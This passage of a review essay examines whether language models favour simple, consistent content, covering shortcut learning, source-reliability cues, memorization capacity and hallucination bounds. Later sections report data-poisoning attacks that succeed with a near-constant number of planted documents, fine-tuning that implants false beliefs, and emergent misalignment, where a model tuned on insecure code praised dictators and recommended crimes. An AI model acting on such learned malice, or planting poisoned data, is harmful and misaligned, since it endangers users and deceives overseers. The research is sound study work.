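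Another experiment is harder to reconcile with it. Shah and colleagues generated points with 50 coordinates. One coordinate separated the two classes with a single threshold but was uninformative for 10 percent of the points, so it allowed at most 95 percent accuracy. In each of the other 49, the classes alternated in seven bands, and any one of them was enough for perfect accuracy. With 40,000 training examples, networks relied only on the simple coordinate and scored about 95 percent on test data. Tuning the learning rate and other settings did not help. When the researchers removed the simple coordinate, networks learned the bands from the same number of examples and scored 100 percent.

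If training favored the shortest program, the networks would have switched features long before 40,000 examples. Using the simple coordinate requires an extra 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits in all, while a seven-band rule needs only five more thresholds, at about ten bits each, or 50 bits in all. The networks fit more than 98 percent of their training labels, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions that the simple coordinate left over instead of learning the perfect rule that was available.

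However, there may be no conflict if features are compared by how easy they are to learn. Suppose a network loses 1 bit per label on n examples before it finds the bands. With 0.1 bits of waste per example, the switch comes at about 10n examples, so a network trained on 40,000 examples would switch only if it could learn the bands from fewer than 4,000. Shah and colleagues showed that 40,000 examples were enough to learn the bands, which leaves open whether more data would have produced a switch.

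Relying on one simple feature makes a network fragile. When Shah and colleagues searched for a small change that would flip a network's answers on the combined images, 99.3 percent of the change was in the digit pixels. The network's confidence stayed high even when the photograph contradicted the digit. Averaging several networks, or training them on deliberately altered inputs, did not make them use the complex features.

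Later work suggests why a network may fail to switch. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends on whether two input bits differ, while a third bit nearly always matches the label. The network learns the third bit first. Once it classifies most examples confidently, the loss on those examples is close to zero and little gradient remains to teach it the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network gets almost all of them wrong, even with enough data to have learned the true rule if there were no shortcut. They also have preliminary evidence that when exceptions are common, the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut as well.

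The same dependence on exceptions appears with photographs. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that added a shortcut to CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images was 78.2 percent when the shortcut had a correlation of 0.5 with the label and 58.5 percent at 0.95. With a perfect shortcut it was 10.2 percent, which is chance for ten classes. The drop to chance fits the formula, since a perfect shortcut leaves no exceptions to encode, but it also fits the vanishing-gradient explanation, which doesn't involve description length.

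### Easy to learn or short to describe

A rule can become easier to learn even if it barely changes. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave networks two features that were equally simple in form, but multiplied one by up to 64 in the input. The networks tended to rely on the amplified feature, sometimes even when it was less predictive (85 percent versus 90). Similarly, in pictures of a circle and a square whose colors predicted the label, enlarging the circle made the networks rely more on its color.

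Multiplying a number by 64 adds only a few bits to a program, so program length can't explain this preference. Hermann and colleagues use the term "availability" for how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. Nonlinear models were biased toward the more available feature, and the bias grew with depth, while linear models showed little bias. The easy feature in a shortcut experiment is often easy for reasons other than a short description, such as its size in the image, so these experiments don't show directly that networks favor rules with short descriptions.

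### What this implies for pretraining

Language models can also move from a general rule to a memorized list. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained transformers to predict balls drawn from urns. Each sequence came from one urn in a fixed set, and the urns held different mixtures of balls. A model can make predictions by counting the balls in the sequence so far, which works for any urn. It can also memorize the mixtures in the training urns and infer which urn the sequence came from, which gives a lower training loss but takes longer to describe. With a moderate number of urns, the transformers first behaved as if they were counting and later as if they had memorized the mixtures, and this change came later when there were more urns.

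Wurgaft and colleagues modeled the log odds in favor of the list after N training steps as

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK,

where ΔL is the list's advantage in loss, ΔK is its extra complexity after an adjustment for the network, and γ and α are fitted constants. The switch comes when the expression is zero. If α were 0 and γ were 1, this would be the earlier crossover formula. With α above 0, evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of steps, so at α = 1/2, for example, doubling ΔK makes the switch take four times as long.

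They estimated complexity by running standard compressors on the code and data for each strategy, so their measure does not depend on how easy each strategy is to learn. However, the adjustment is a fitted power, which gives the theory some freedom to match the results. They fitted three constants for each of three kinds of task, and the predicted balance between rule and list correlated with the transformers' behavior at 0.98 or higher. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorized more. The tasks were small and had only two serious candidate strategies.

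When a model learns in context, the log loss can itself penalize complexity. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) shows that the loss summed over a context is a prequential code length, so training rewards a model for finding the pattern in a context quickly. The penalty applies to what the model infers from the context, not to the model's own weights.

For pretraining, the N that matters is the number of times a pattern applies, which can be small even in a huge corpus. In a trillion tokens, a pattern that applies to one token in a million and saves 0.1 bits each time saves 100,000 bits, enough to offset the length of a fairly complicated description. At the same rate, a pattern that applies a thousand times saves only 100 bits. Simplicity should therefore matter most for subjects with little text. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier learning can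 also shorten the description a complex pattern needs, because a pretrained model already has some of the parts.

Developers can also change N for particular patterns. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a method that briefly trains a small model to find examples with features that models learn late, then repeats or rephrases those examples in the main training set. This made learning speed more even and lowered validation loss.

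However, a larger corpus does not always favor consistent content. It can also make a list worth learning despite the added complexity, if the entries recur often enough, as the watermarks did.

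## Sources that agree with the rest of the training data

A model can't work out a stranger's date of birth from rules, as it can a sum, so when two documents give different dates, nothing in the dates shows which is right. But if newspapers agree with the rest of the training data more often than novels do, a model could learn from that agreement to favor newspapers in general.

### Newspapers against novels

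Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts: date and place of birth, university, major and employer. They presented one set in five biographies written in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in five written in another style, such as a novel's. They fine-tuned (further trained) LLaMA-2-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, on these biographies. For each fact, they compared the probabilities the model gave to two short, plain sentences, one stating each version.

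The newspaper version was more probable than the novel version in 63.9 percent of pairs, and more probable than the social media version in 60.7 percent. Results for scientific reports were similar to those for newspapers, and versions from correctly spelled biographies were more probable than versions from misspelled ones in 59.5 percent of pairs. When the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, the newspaper version was still more probable than the novel version in 64.8 percent of pairs, so the result was not caused by the plain test sentences resembling newspaper prose.

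Each version appeared in five biographies, so frequency matching predicts no preference. But because the score only counts pairs, it doesn't show how far the model's probabilities moved from an even split. Accuracy on noisy labels has the same limitation.

A simpler possible explanation for the model's preference is that facts are easier to learn from formal text. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, with no conflicts, it learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports and ended with higher accuracy. One of the novel-style biographies begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803", and such padding might make the date harder to learn. The model would then favor newspapers without having learned anything about their reliability.

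### Changing which source the other data supports

To tell the two explanations apart, Li and colleagues used sources that differed only in an invented newspaper name at the start of each biography. They divided the people in the biographies into two groups. For the first group, sources A and B gave different versions of the facts, and further biographies with no named source supported one of the two versions. For the second group, each source gave its version once, and no other biography favored either version. They tested the model only on the second group.

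When the unlabeled biographies in the first group supported A and B equally (5:5), the score for the second group stayed close to 50 percent. When they supported A nine times as often as B (9:1), the model also favored A's version of the second group's facts. The same preference appeared with a less obvious cue, where every biography cited the same newspaper but A's issue numbers were below 1,000 and B's were above. The preference grew during training and leveled off around the tenth pass through the data.

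The same method changed the model's preference between styles. The model no longer favored newspapers over novels when the unlabeled biographies supported both equally, and it favored novels when they supported novels nine to one. Ease of learning alone can't explain this reversal, because the styles themselves had not changed. The experiment shows that agreement with other documents is enough to create such a preference. The original preference for newspapers may have arisen in another way during pretraining, since data that can reverse a preference need not resemble the data that produced it.

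Frequency matching explains the preference for A if we count agreement between documents. The test sentences named no source, and nine out of ten unlabeled biographies in the first group agreed with A. A model that extended this proportion to new people would give A's version a probability of 0.9, so it need not favor A by more than the data warrant. The frequency of the claims or the sources can't explain the preference, because each version of a tested fact appeared exactly once, and A and B appeared equally often.

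### Random strings as sources

A learned cue could also change how much a model takes from text it reads later in training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases and wrote questions and answers about them, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Separate documents contained definitions, each made of a tag, which was a random string that stood for the source, followed by an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

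In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with one tag always fit the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. For example, if a definition with the unreliable tag linked an alias to Socrates, the answers about that alias were false of Socrates. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. The researchers then asked it about those aliases.

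The model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, answered more accurately when the definition had the reliable tag, and the difference was small but clear over 20 runs. The training losses on the two kinds of definition were nearly identical, so the model had learned to predict both about equally well. But it internalized the definitions with the reliable tag more, meaning that it was more inclined to treat them as true when answering related questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in the first stage changed what the model learned from the second. The second stage included no questions that a definition could help to answer, so nothing in it rewarded the difference.

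The gap depended on how well the tags predicted whether a definition was correct. When they didn't predict it at all, the model treated both tags alike. When they predicted it for 95 percent of the aliases in the first stage, the model internalized false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. The training answers about those aliases contradicted the false definitions, so the tag influenced the model more than direct evidence did.

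The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and grew with size. Small models may not know enough to notice that a definition is wrong, for instance that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom, so this growth does not necessarily mean that larger models are better at tracking sources. In a simpler version of the experiment, in which aliases stood for whole numbers, a far smaller model trained from scratch also showed the effect, but weakly.

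Krasheninnikov and colleagues also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did best on definitions with the unseen tag, second best on those with the reliable tag, and worst on those with the unreliable tag. This does not fit the idea that the model learned to rely more on the reliable tag, and the researchers do not know why it happened. Perhaps the first stage of training weakened the response to both familiar tags, but more for the unreliable one, in which case the gap between them partly reflects a learned discount. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unseen one.

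### How a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which are compatible. The first concerns gradients. Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_Q the gradient of the loss on the questions about the same alias. A small training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the questions by about

−η g_D · g_Q.

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answers. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition without affecting its answers. The researchers measured the angle on definitions the model had not yet trained on and found that the gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag.

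This explains how the effect could arise, but not why the first stage would align the gradients. One possible reason is that stochastic gradient descent is known to favor weights at which different batches of data produce similar gradients. This tendency is stronger with small batches, so the gap should shrink as batches grow. It did, and it nearly vanished when each step used all the data. But accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so the batch-size experiment is only weak evidence for this explanation.

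The second explanation is selective retrieval. A model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways and learn to use only those with the reliable tag when it answers a question. New definitions with that tag would then be stored where the model already retrieves information. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to identify which tag had introduced the alias in a question. The probe failed with the standard word order. The model is therefore unlikely to recall the tag and use it to select definitions, but it might still retrieve information only from the place where it stores reliable definitions.

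### A learned cue and a built-in bias

Random networks have a simplicity bias before training, but the preference for a tag develops during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random strings as tags and drew new ones for every run, so no property of the architecture could consistently favor the reliable tag. Similarly, Li and colleagues reversed the preference for newspapers by changing the surrounding data.

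Simplicity may still help explain why a model would track sources at all. The first stage included 2,000 definitions, half with each tag. No rule connects an alias to a name, but the tag makes a definition's correctness predictable. Recording each definition's correctness separately takes 2,000 bits, while a rule for which tag to rely on takes only a few. If each tag were a correct guide only 90 percent of the time, recording the exceptions would take about 0.47 bits per definition, or 940 bits in all, so the rule would still save more than half.

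Log loss doesn't count the bits stored in the weights, so the saving alone would not make a model learn the rule. But the rule also applies to new definitions, so a model that tracks sources will have a lower loss on any later documents that depend on which claims are correct.

None of this favors true claims as such. If most documents repeat a falsehood, a source that also repeats it will look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model this way.

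### Truthfulness as a persona

A list of reliable sources would itself be long in a corpus with millions of authors. It could be much shorter if reliable authors share features, such as a formal style or agreement on well-known facts. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models group authors by such features. They call each group a persona, and suggest that a model infers the persona from the context and continues the text accordingly.

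One experiment used Alpaca, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training it on true answers to some questions about common misconceptions raised the share of truthful answers to other, unrelated questions from 39 to 74 percent, according to an automated judge. According to human raters, the share rose from 32 to 58 percent. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions produced no gain, so practice at answering questions is not enough to explain the improvement.

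The evidence is weaker on a second set of misconceptions, where truthfulness rose only from 54 to 59 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure. Joshi and colleagues also note that the right answer to many questions in the first set is "no". Some of the gain there may come from learning to reject a question's premise.

A smaller experiment shows what kind of data a model needs to form such a group. Joshi and colleagues generated equations by invented authors, using four operators. Each operator had two meanings, one of which they called true. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction. They trained a small transformer on the equations, each labeled with its author. Some authors used all four operators. Others used only three, so the researchers could test what the model predicted for them on the fourth.

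In one version of the data, two of the authors who used all four operators nearly always followed the true meanings, and a third nearly always followed the false ones. A model trained on this data predicted true answers on the fourth operator for an author who had been truthful on the other three, and false answers for one who had been untruthful. In another version, each author who used all four operators was truthful on a different pair. This data also included true answers for every operator, but the model's predictions followed no clear pattern, and it gave false answers for the most truthful of the tested authors.

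Joshi and colleagues made the true and false meanings equally easy to compute and assigned them at random, so swapping the words "true" and "false" would not change the experiment. The experiment therefore supports the idea that models group authors who agree with one another, but it gives no reason to expect models to favor the truthful group. They leave open whether true statements in real text are simpler to model.

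The value of such grouping can be calculated for a simple case. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on pairs of statements that were either both correct, with probability ρ, or both random. If there are very many possible answers, a model that infers from the first statement which case it is in saves

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

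bits on the second. That is a full bit when half the pairs are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. In the latter case, their one-layer model memorized the correct answers within about 1,000 batches and took about 7,500 to start distinguishing correct pairs from random ones. The individual facts came first and the general cue later.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in a large pretrained model, Llama 3 8B. The probability of a correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

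They also looked for clusters of false statements in real news articles. Two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text, because the labels record only whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that two meetings did not take place would count as a cluster of false statements.

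### Repetition against credibility

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how sources named in a prompt affect which claims language models favor. They gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of a fictional person, and asked which value was right. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the probabilities of the answers moved. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

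Repetition reversed this order. The researchers set one table from a government agency against information from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| Social media side of the conflict | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 |
| One table, naming two users | 6.2 |

Repeating the text made a large difference even when both copies came from the same user and so added no evidence. Attributing the text to a second user without repeating it made little difference, and the models continued to favor the government agency. Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original ranking of the sources.

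Models can also misuse explicit information about reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved toward a predictor's answer even when the prompt stated that the predictor was right 0 percent of the time, which should have moved them away from it.

These experiments test how models with fixed weights use text in a prompt, so they don't show what happens when a model trains on repeated claims. A tendency to copy text that appears twice in a prompt could produce Schuster and colleagues' result without any comparable effect in training.

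Fine-tuning provides a closer comparison. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F. The model adopted the claim to the same extent whether they rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat on some tests, but it mattered more that the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly.

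This seems to conflict with the finding that models learn which sources to favor, but the training data was different. The synthetic documents all supported the same claim, so the model never needed a cue to choose between conflicting sources. The fine-tuning data also contained no evidence that one kind of source was more accurate than another. Slocum and colleagues' result suggests that famous names add little when thousands of documents already agree.

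### The missing pretraining experiment

The main experiments on source cues all used fine-tuning or small artificial datasets. Li and colleagues cite the cost of a controlled pretraining experiment, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave realistic data to future work. Later studies of pretraining address the question only indirectly. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether a model could recall it, and that this relationship appeared early and strengthened over time. This supports the frequency explanation, but reliable sources also often agree on the facts that many documents repeat.

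Labels can mark how often a subject appears in training, as well as whether a document is accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a fixed string marked documents about subjects that appeared often in training. The string helped the model answer questions about those documents, even though the unmarked documents were not wrong. A preference for newspapers could arise the same way if newspapers tend to cover subjects that other documents also cover.

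Pretraining also makes sources harder to compare. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models often process one document at a time, and rarely several on the same subject together. A model therefore has to store what it learns about a source in its weights and apply it to later documents. Some researchers have attached a web address to each training document, which would make this easier, but so far only in small proofs of concept.

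Researchers could test this directly with such models by varying how often each site agrees with the rest of the corpus while keeping the number of documents from each site the same. Two sites could then disagree about new facts, with the less reliable site repeating its version more and more often. The number of repetitions needed to change the model's preference would measure how much frequency it takes to outweigh a site's reliability.

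## Facts that no rule predicts

Language models can recite birthdays, names and whole passages of text that no rule predicts, so any advantage for consistent content must be a matter of degree. The size of that advantage depends mostly on how often an item recurs in the training data and how much capacity the model has to store it.

### When storing a fact pays

Suppose a fact about a person takes 10 bits to state, like one choice out of about a thousand. The model must also store which person the fact belongs to, and singling out one person in a million takes about 20 bits, for a total of about 30. If the model doesn't store the fact, it incurs 10 bits of log loss each time the fact occurs. The two totals are equal at three occurrences, and storing the fact takes fewer bits from the fourth onward.

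In general, storing a fact of v bits with an address of a bits saves more bits than it uses if the fact occurs more than 1 + a/v times. A yes-or-no fact with a 20-bit address must occur more than 21 times. Facts that share an address need fewer occurrences. Five 10-bit facts about one person with a shared 20-bit address take 70 bits to store and save 50 bits whenever a document states them all, so storing them saves bits overall from the second such document.

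A rule can be worth storing even if no single case recurs. Suppose a thousand people each have a 10-bit attribute that occurs in two documents. A model that stores none of the attributes incurs 20,000 bits of log loss, and storing them as a list takes 30,000 bits. If a 60-bit rule generated them all, the total would be 60 bits, and after six occurrences the rule would have saved as many bits as it takes to store, even if each occurrence involved a different person.

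Gradient descent doesn't make this calculation. Log loss doesn't include storage, so a model with spare capacity can lower its loss by memorizing a fact that occurs only twice. A model can also fail to learn a fact that recurs well past the break-even point, because each occurrence changes the weights only slightly and later updates can undo the change.

### How much a model can hold

In practice, a model's limited capacity raises the number of times a fact must occur to be worth storing. Suppose a model has room for a million 30-bit facts, and the millionth most common fact in its training text occurs 50 times. Storing a rarer fact would mean dropping one that saves more bits, so the threshold rises from 3 occurrences to 50. A 60-bit rule that covers a thousand one-off cases would replace two stored facts, because it saves 10,000 bits and they save 1,000 together.

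*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured models' capacity to memorize by training small transformers on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Any log loss below 704 bits per string had to come from memorization. As the dataset grew, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

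These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best weights. One model reached only about 55 percent of its usual total on a dataset of eight million strings, even though each string had come up about 250 times in training, judging by the reported settings. Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have closed the gap.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) had earlier estimated that a model stores 2 bits of knowledge per weight when training repeats each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, or about 470 million facts of 30 bits each. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights holds 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the roughly 7 terabytes of text used to train one recent model of that size.

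When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they had no capacity left. With more data, they memorized less of each passage and began to predict new text better. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that a model at capacity has to share information between examples. If so, limited capacity creates some pressure toward short descriptions, which log loss does not. However, the experiments used small datasets that the models saw many times, while in ordinary pretraining the data exceed the model's capacity many times over.

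A model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having memorized the sequence, so reproducing a string does not prove that the model stored it. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) therefore count a string as memorized only when the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss that a model reaches without training on that string.

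They trained models on strings from artificial grammars in which some rules apply far more often than others. When they counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed level, the most frequent of three strings was memorized first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. Under the stricter test, the order reversed. A frequent string mostly follows common rules that a model can also learn from other strings, so the model can predict it well without having seen it. The models also memorized some strings before reaching their best performance on new strings, so stopping training at that point did not avoid memorization.

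### Common facts first

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, treat training as a two-part code with a limit on the size of the model. In their simplified account of text, each sentence combines syntax with an item of knowledge. Syntax has a fixed number of parameters. Knowledge has no such limit, because new items keep appearing as the text grows, and most of them are rare. After N sentences, an ideal predictor's average excess loss per sentence is at most of the order of

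A / N^(1−α) + B / N,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is for knowledge and the second for syntax. A and B are constants, and α is between 0 and 1 and is higher when rare items make up more of the knowledge. If α is 1/2, a hundred times as much text reduces the syntax term by a factor of 100 but the knowledge term only by a factor of 10. The predictor therefore learns syntax first and then facts, roughly in order of frequency. With limited capacity, it never gets to the rarest facts.

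Pan and colleagues tested this on artificial biographies in which some people appeared much more often than others. The loss first fell for facts of every frequency, which they interpret as the model learning syntax. It then fell for common facts, and later for rarer ones. Larger models learned rarer facts. Each model had a frequency threshold below which it failed to learn facts, even ones it had seen many times. When every person appeared equally often, the loss hardly changed with model size until a critical size, where it dropped sharply.

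Frequency explains the early learning of syntax just as well as a preference for shared rules does, because syntax recurs in every sentence. The same is true of the early learning of n-grams.

Real language models tend to recall a fact more often when more training documents mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

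People given background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts are not harder to learn for some other reason. Kandpal and colleagues also removed the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, which shows that accuracy depended on the documents themselves.

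BLOOM's results also show how far training is from the ideal calculation. When Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. At that rate, a question with ten documents would have about three that give the answer. That is the break-even point for a 10-bit fact, yet BLOOM missed three quarters of these questions. It still missed many questions with 10,000 documents, about 3,300 of which would give the answer.

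Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would need about a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights and found that accuracy on obscure facts rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size. At a given size, newer models were hardly better than older ones. Their accuracy rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the number of weights needed to store facts had fallen as fast as the number needed for reasoning skills, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

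This contrast is consistent with the idea that skills follow rules that a better model can express more briefly, while a founding year always takes about 9 bits. But developers may also work harder on the skills that popular tests measure. Li also dropped questions that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered correctly, which builds some of the correlation with size into the test.

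### Errors on facts seen once

A model asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training data can only guess or decline to answer. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that matches the training distribution must make some errors of this kind, even if the training text contains no errors.

The proof relies on an old statistical estimate. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is close to the probability that the next item will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthdays appear there only once, then about 20 percent of further statements would be about people whose birthdays don't appear there at all. A model that matches the distribution has to produce such statements about 20 percent of the time, and its dates will nearly always be wrong. These errors are about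 people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus, so the model may still remember every birthday it saw once.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know." With probability of at least 99 percent, the error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question gets an answer only once in the data, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the probability that the model and the data give to the answers the model finds likely. For birthdays, E is 364. With a billion examples and s at 20 percent, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 19 percent of its answers wrong.

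Log loss pushes δ toward zero, because whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss. This is a weak form of frequency matching. A model could avoid all the errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but it would then decline to answer more often than the training text does. Post-training can teach a model to decline when it is unsure.

Kalai and Vempala's argument does not apply to facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120523, because a rule extends to new cases. It also gives no reason to expect errors on arbitrary facts that appear many times in the training data. Models still invent paper titles, even though the titles of real papers usually appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

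The bound applies to facts without useful clues. The 2023 proof assumes that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, though *Innovation* (2026) describes a weaker version that allows the probability to vary by a fixed factor. The bound also doesn't give the size of the effect in a particular model. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) draws only qualitative conclusions from its experiments because the strength of the relationship varied so much between models and datasets.

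### A few documents that agree

An item's share of the training data can be a poor guide to whether a model learns it. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to teach the model an unwanted behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The attack needed a nearly constant number of planted documents, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest.

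The break-even calculation suggests why. The number of occurrences needed to make an association worth storing depends on its length and address, and the address grows only slightly with the corpus. Planted documents are few, but they all repeat the same association. If ordinary text rarely contains the situation they describe, it also rarely contradicts them. The planted response can then be almost the only one in the training data for that situation, however small its share of the whole corpus. A model that matched frequencies within each context would learn it without any preference for simple content.

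### Repetition and varied examples

Documents can agree by repeating one sentence or by stating the same fact in different ways. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by fine-tuning Qwen3, a family of open language models, on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One condition repeated the statement in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

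After training on repetitions of a single fact, a model could often state the fact but not use it. For example, it might say that Zorvathine melts in the cold but not conclude that a Zorvathine container would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. The share of answers that at least stated the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question correctly. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Training on the repeated fact for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using it.

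One interpretation is that varied examples turn an arbitrary fact into a small rule. No other fact predicts Zorvathine's melting point, but learning it helps the model predict all 24 examples. When a single sentence is repeated instead, the model can predict it by learning only the sequence of words.

The difference was larger when the researchers trained a model on twenty facts one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen facts after training on repetition, compared with 46 percent after training on varied examples. To find out why, they trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, changing the type of training data separately for each part. The table shows the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

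| Training data for the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Varied examples did not make the first fact more durable. Its durability depended on whether the later training used repetition, possibly because repeating one sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the size of the change. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models retain consistent content better.

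When a model can no longer answer questions about a fact, it may have lost access to the fact while keeping some trace of it in its weights, though the researchers did not show that anyone could recover the fact. For 54 cases in which repetition left the model unable to answer any question about a fact, they measured the log-probability of a sentence stating it. A median of 69 percent of the increase from the original training remained. About 69 percent of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. Most of the invented facts contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, and the model learned them one at a time, whereas pretraining mixes facts together.

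### Which errors a model keeps

Scattered content is most likely to be kept when the same item recurs, so some arbitrary errors will survive in a corpus that contradicts itself. Suppose a wrong answer to one of a million arithmetic problems is one of sixteen equally likely strings. Storing it takes 24 bits, 4 for the string and 20 for the address, and saves 4 bits each time the answer occurs, so it saves space overall only if the answer occurs at least seven times. (The earlier example needed no addresses because its list covered every problem in order.) A typing error that appears once is well below that threshold.

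A false birth date copied into thousands of documents is far above the threshold, even though no rule predicts it. A large model will probably store it alongside the true date.

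## One general trait or many exceptions in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves as well as which facts it knows. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on bad answers to medical questions. The model could learn an exception, giving bad advice about medicine and behaving as before on everything else. Or it could learn a general trait, such as malice, that produces bad answers on every subject. Both fit the training data, which cover only medicine. The outcome is therefore evidence about whether networks learn simple functions when several fit the data. It doesn't test how a model divides its probability among contradictory statements.

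### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models often learn the general trait. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with human values. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6 percent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so insecure code alone does not produce it.

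Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight other subjects, including law and car maintenance. It also appeared in models without safety training. Reinforcement learning produced it too, even though the model receives a score for each answer instead of examples to copy.

### Forcing the narrow solution

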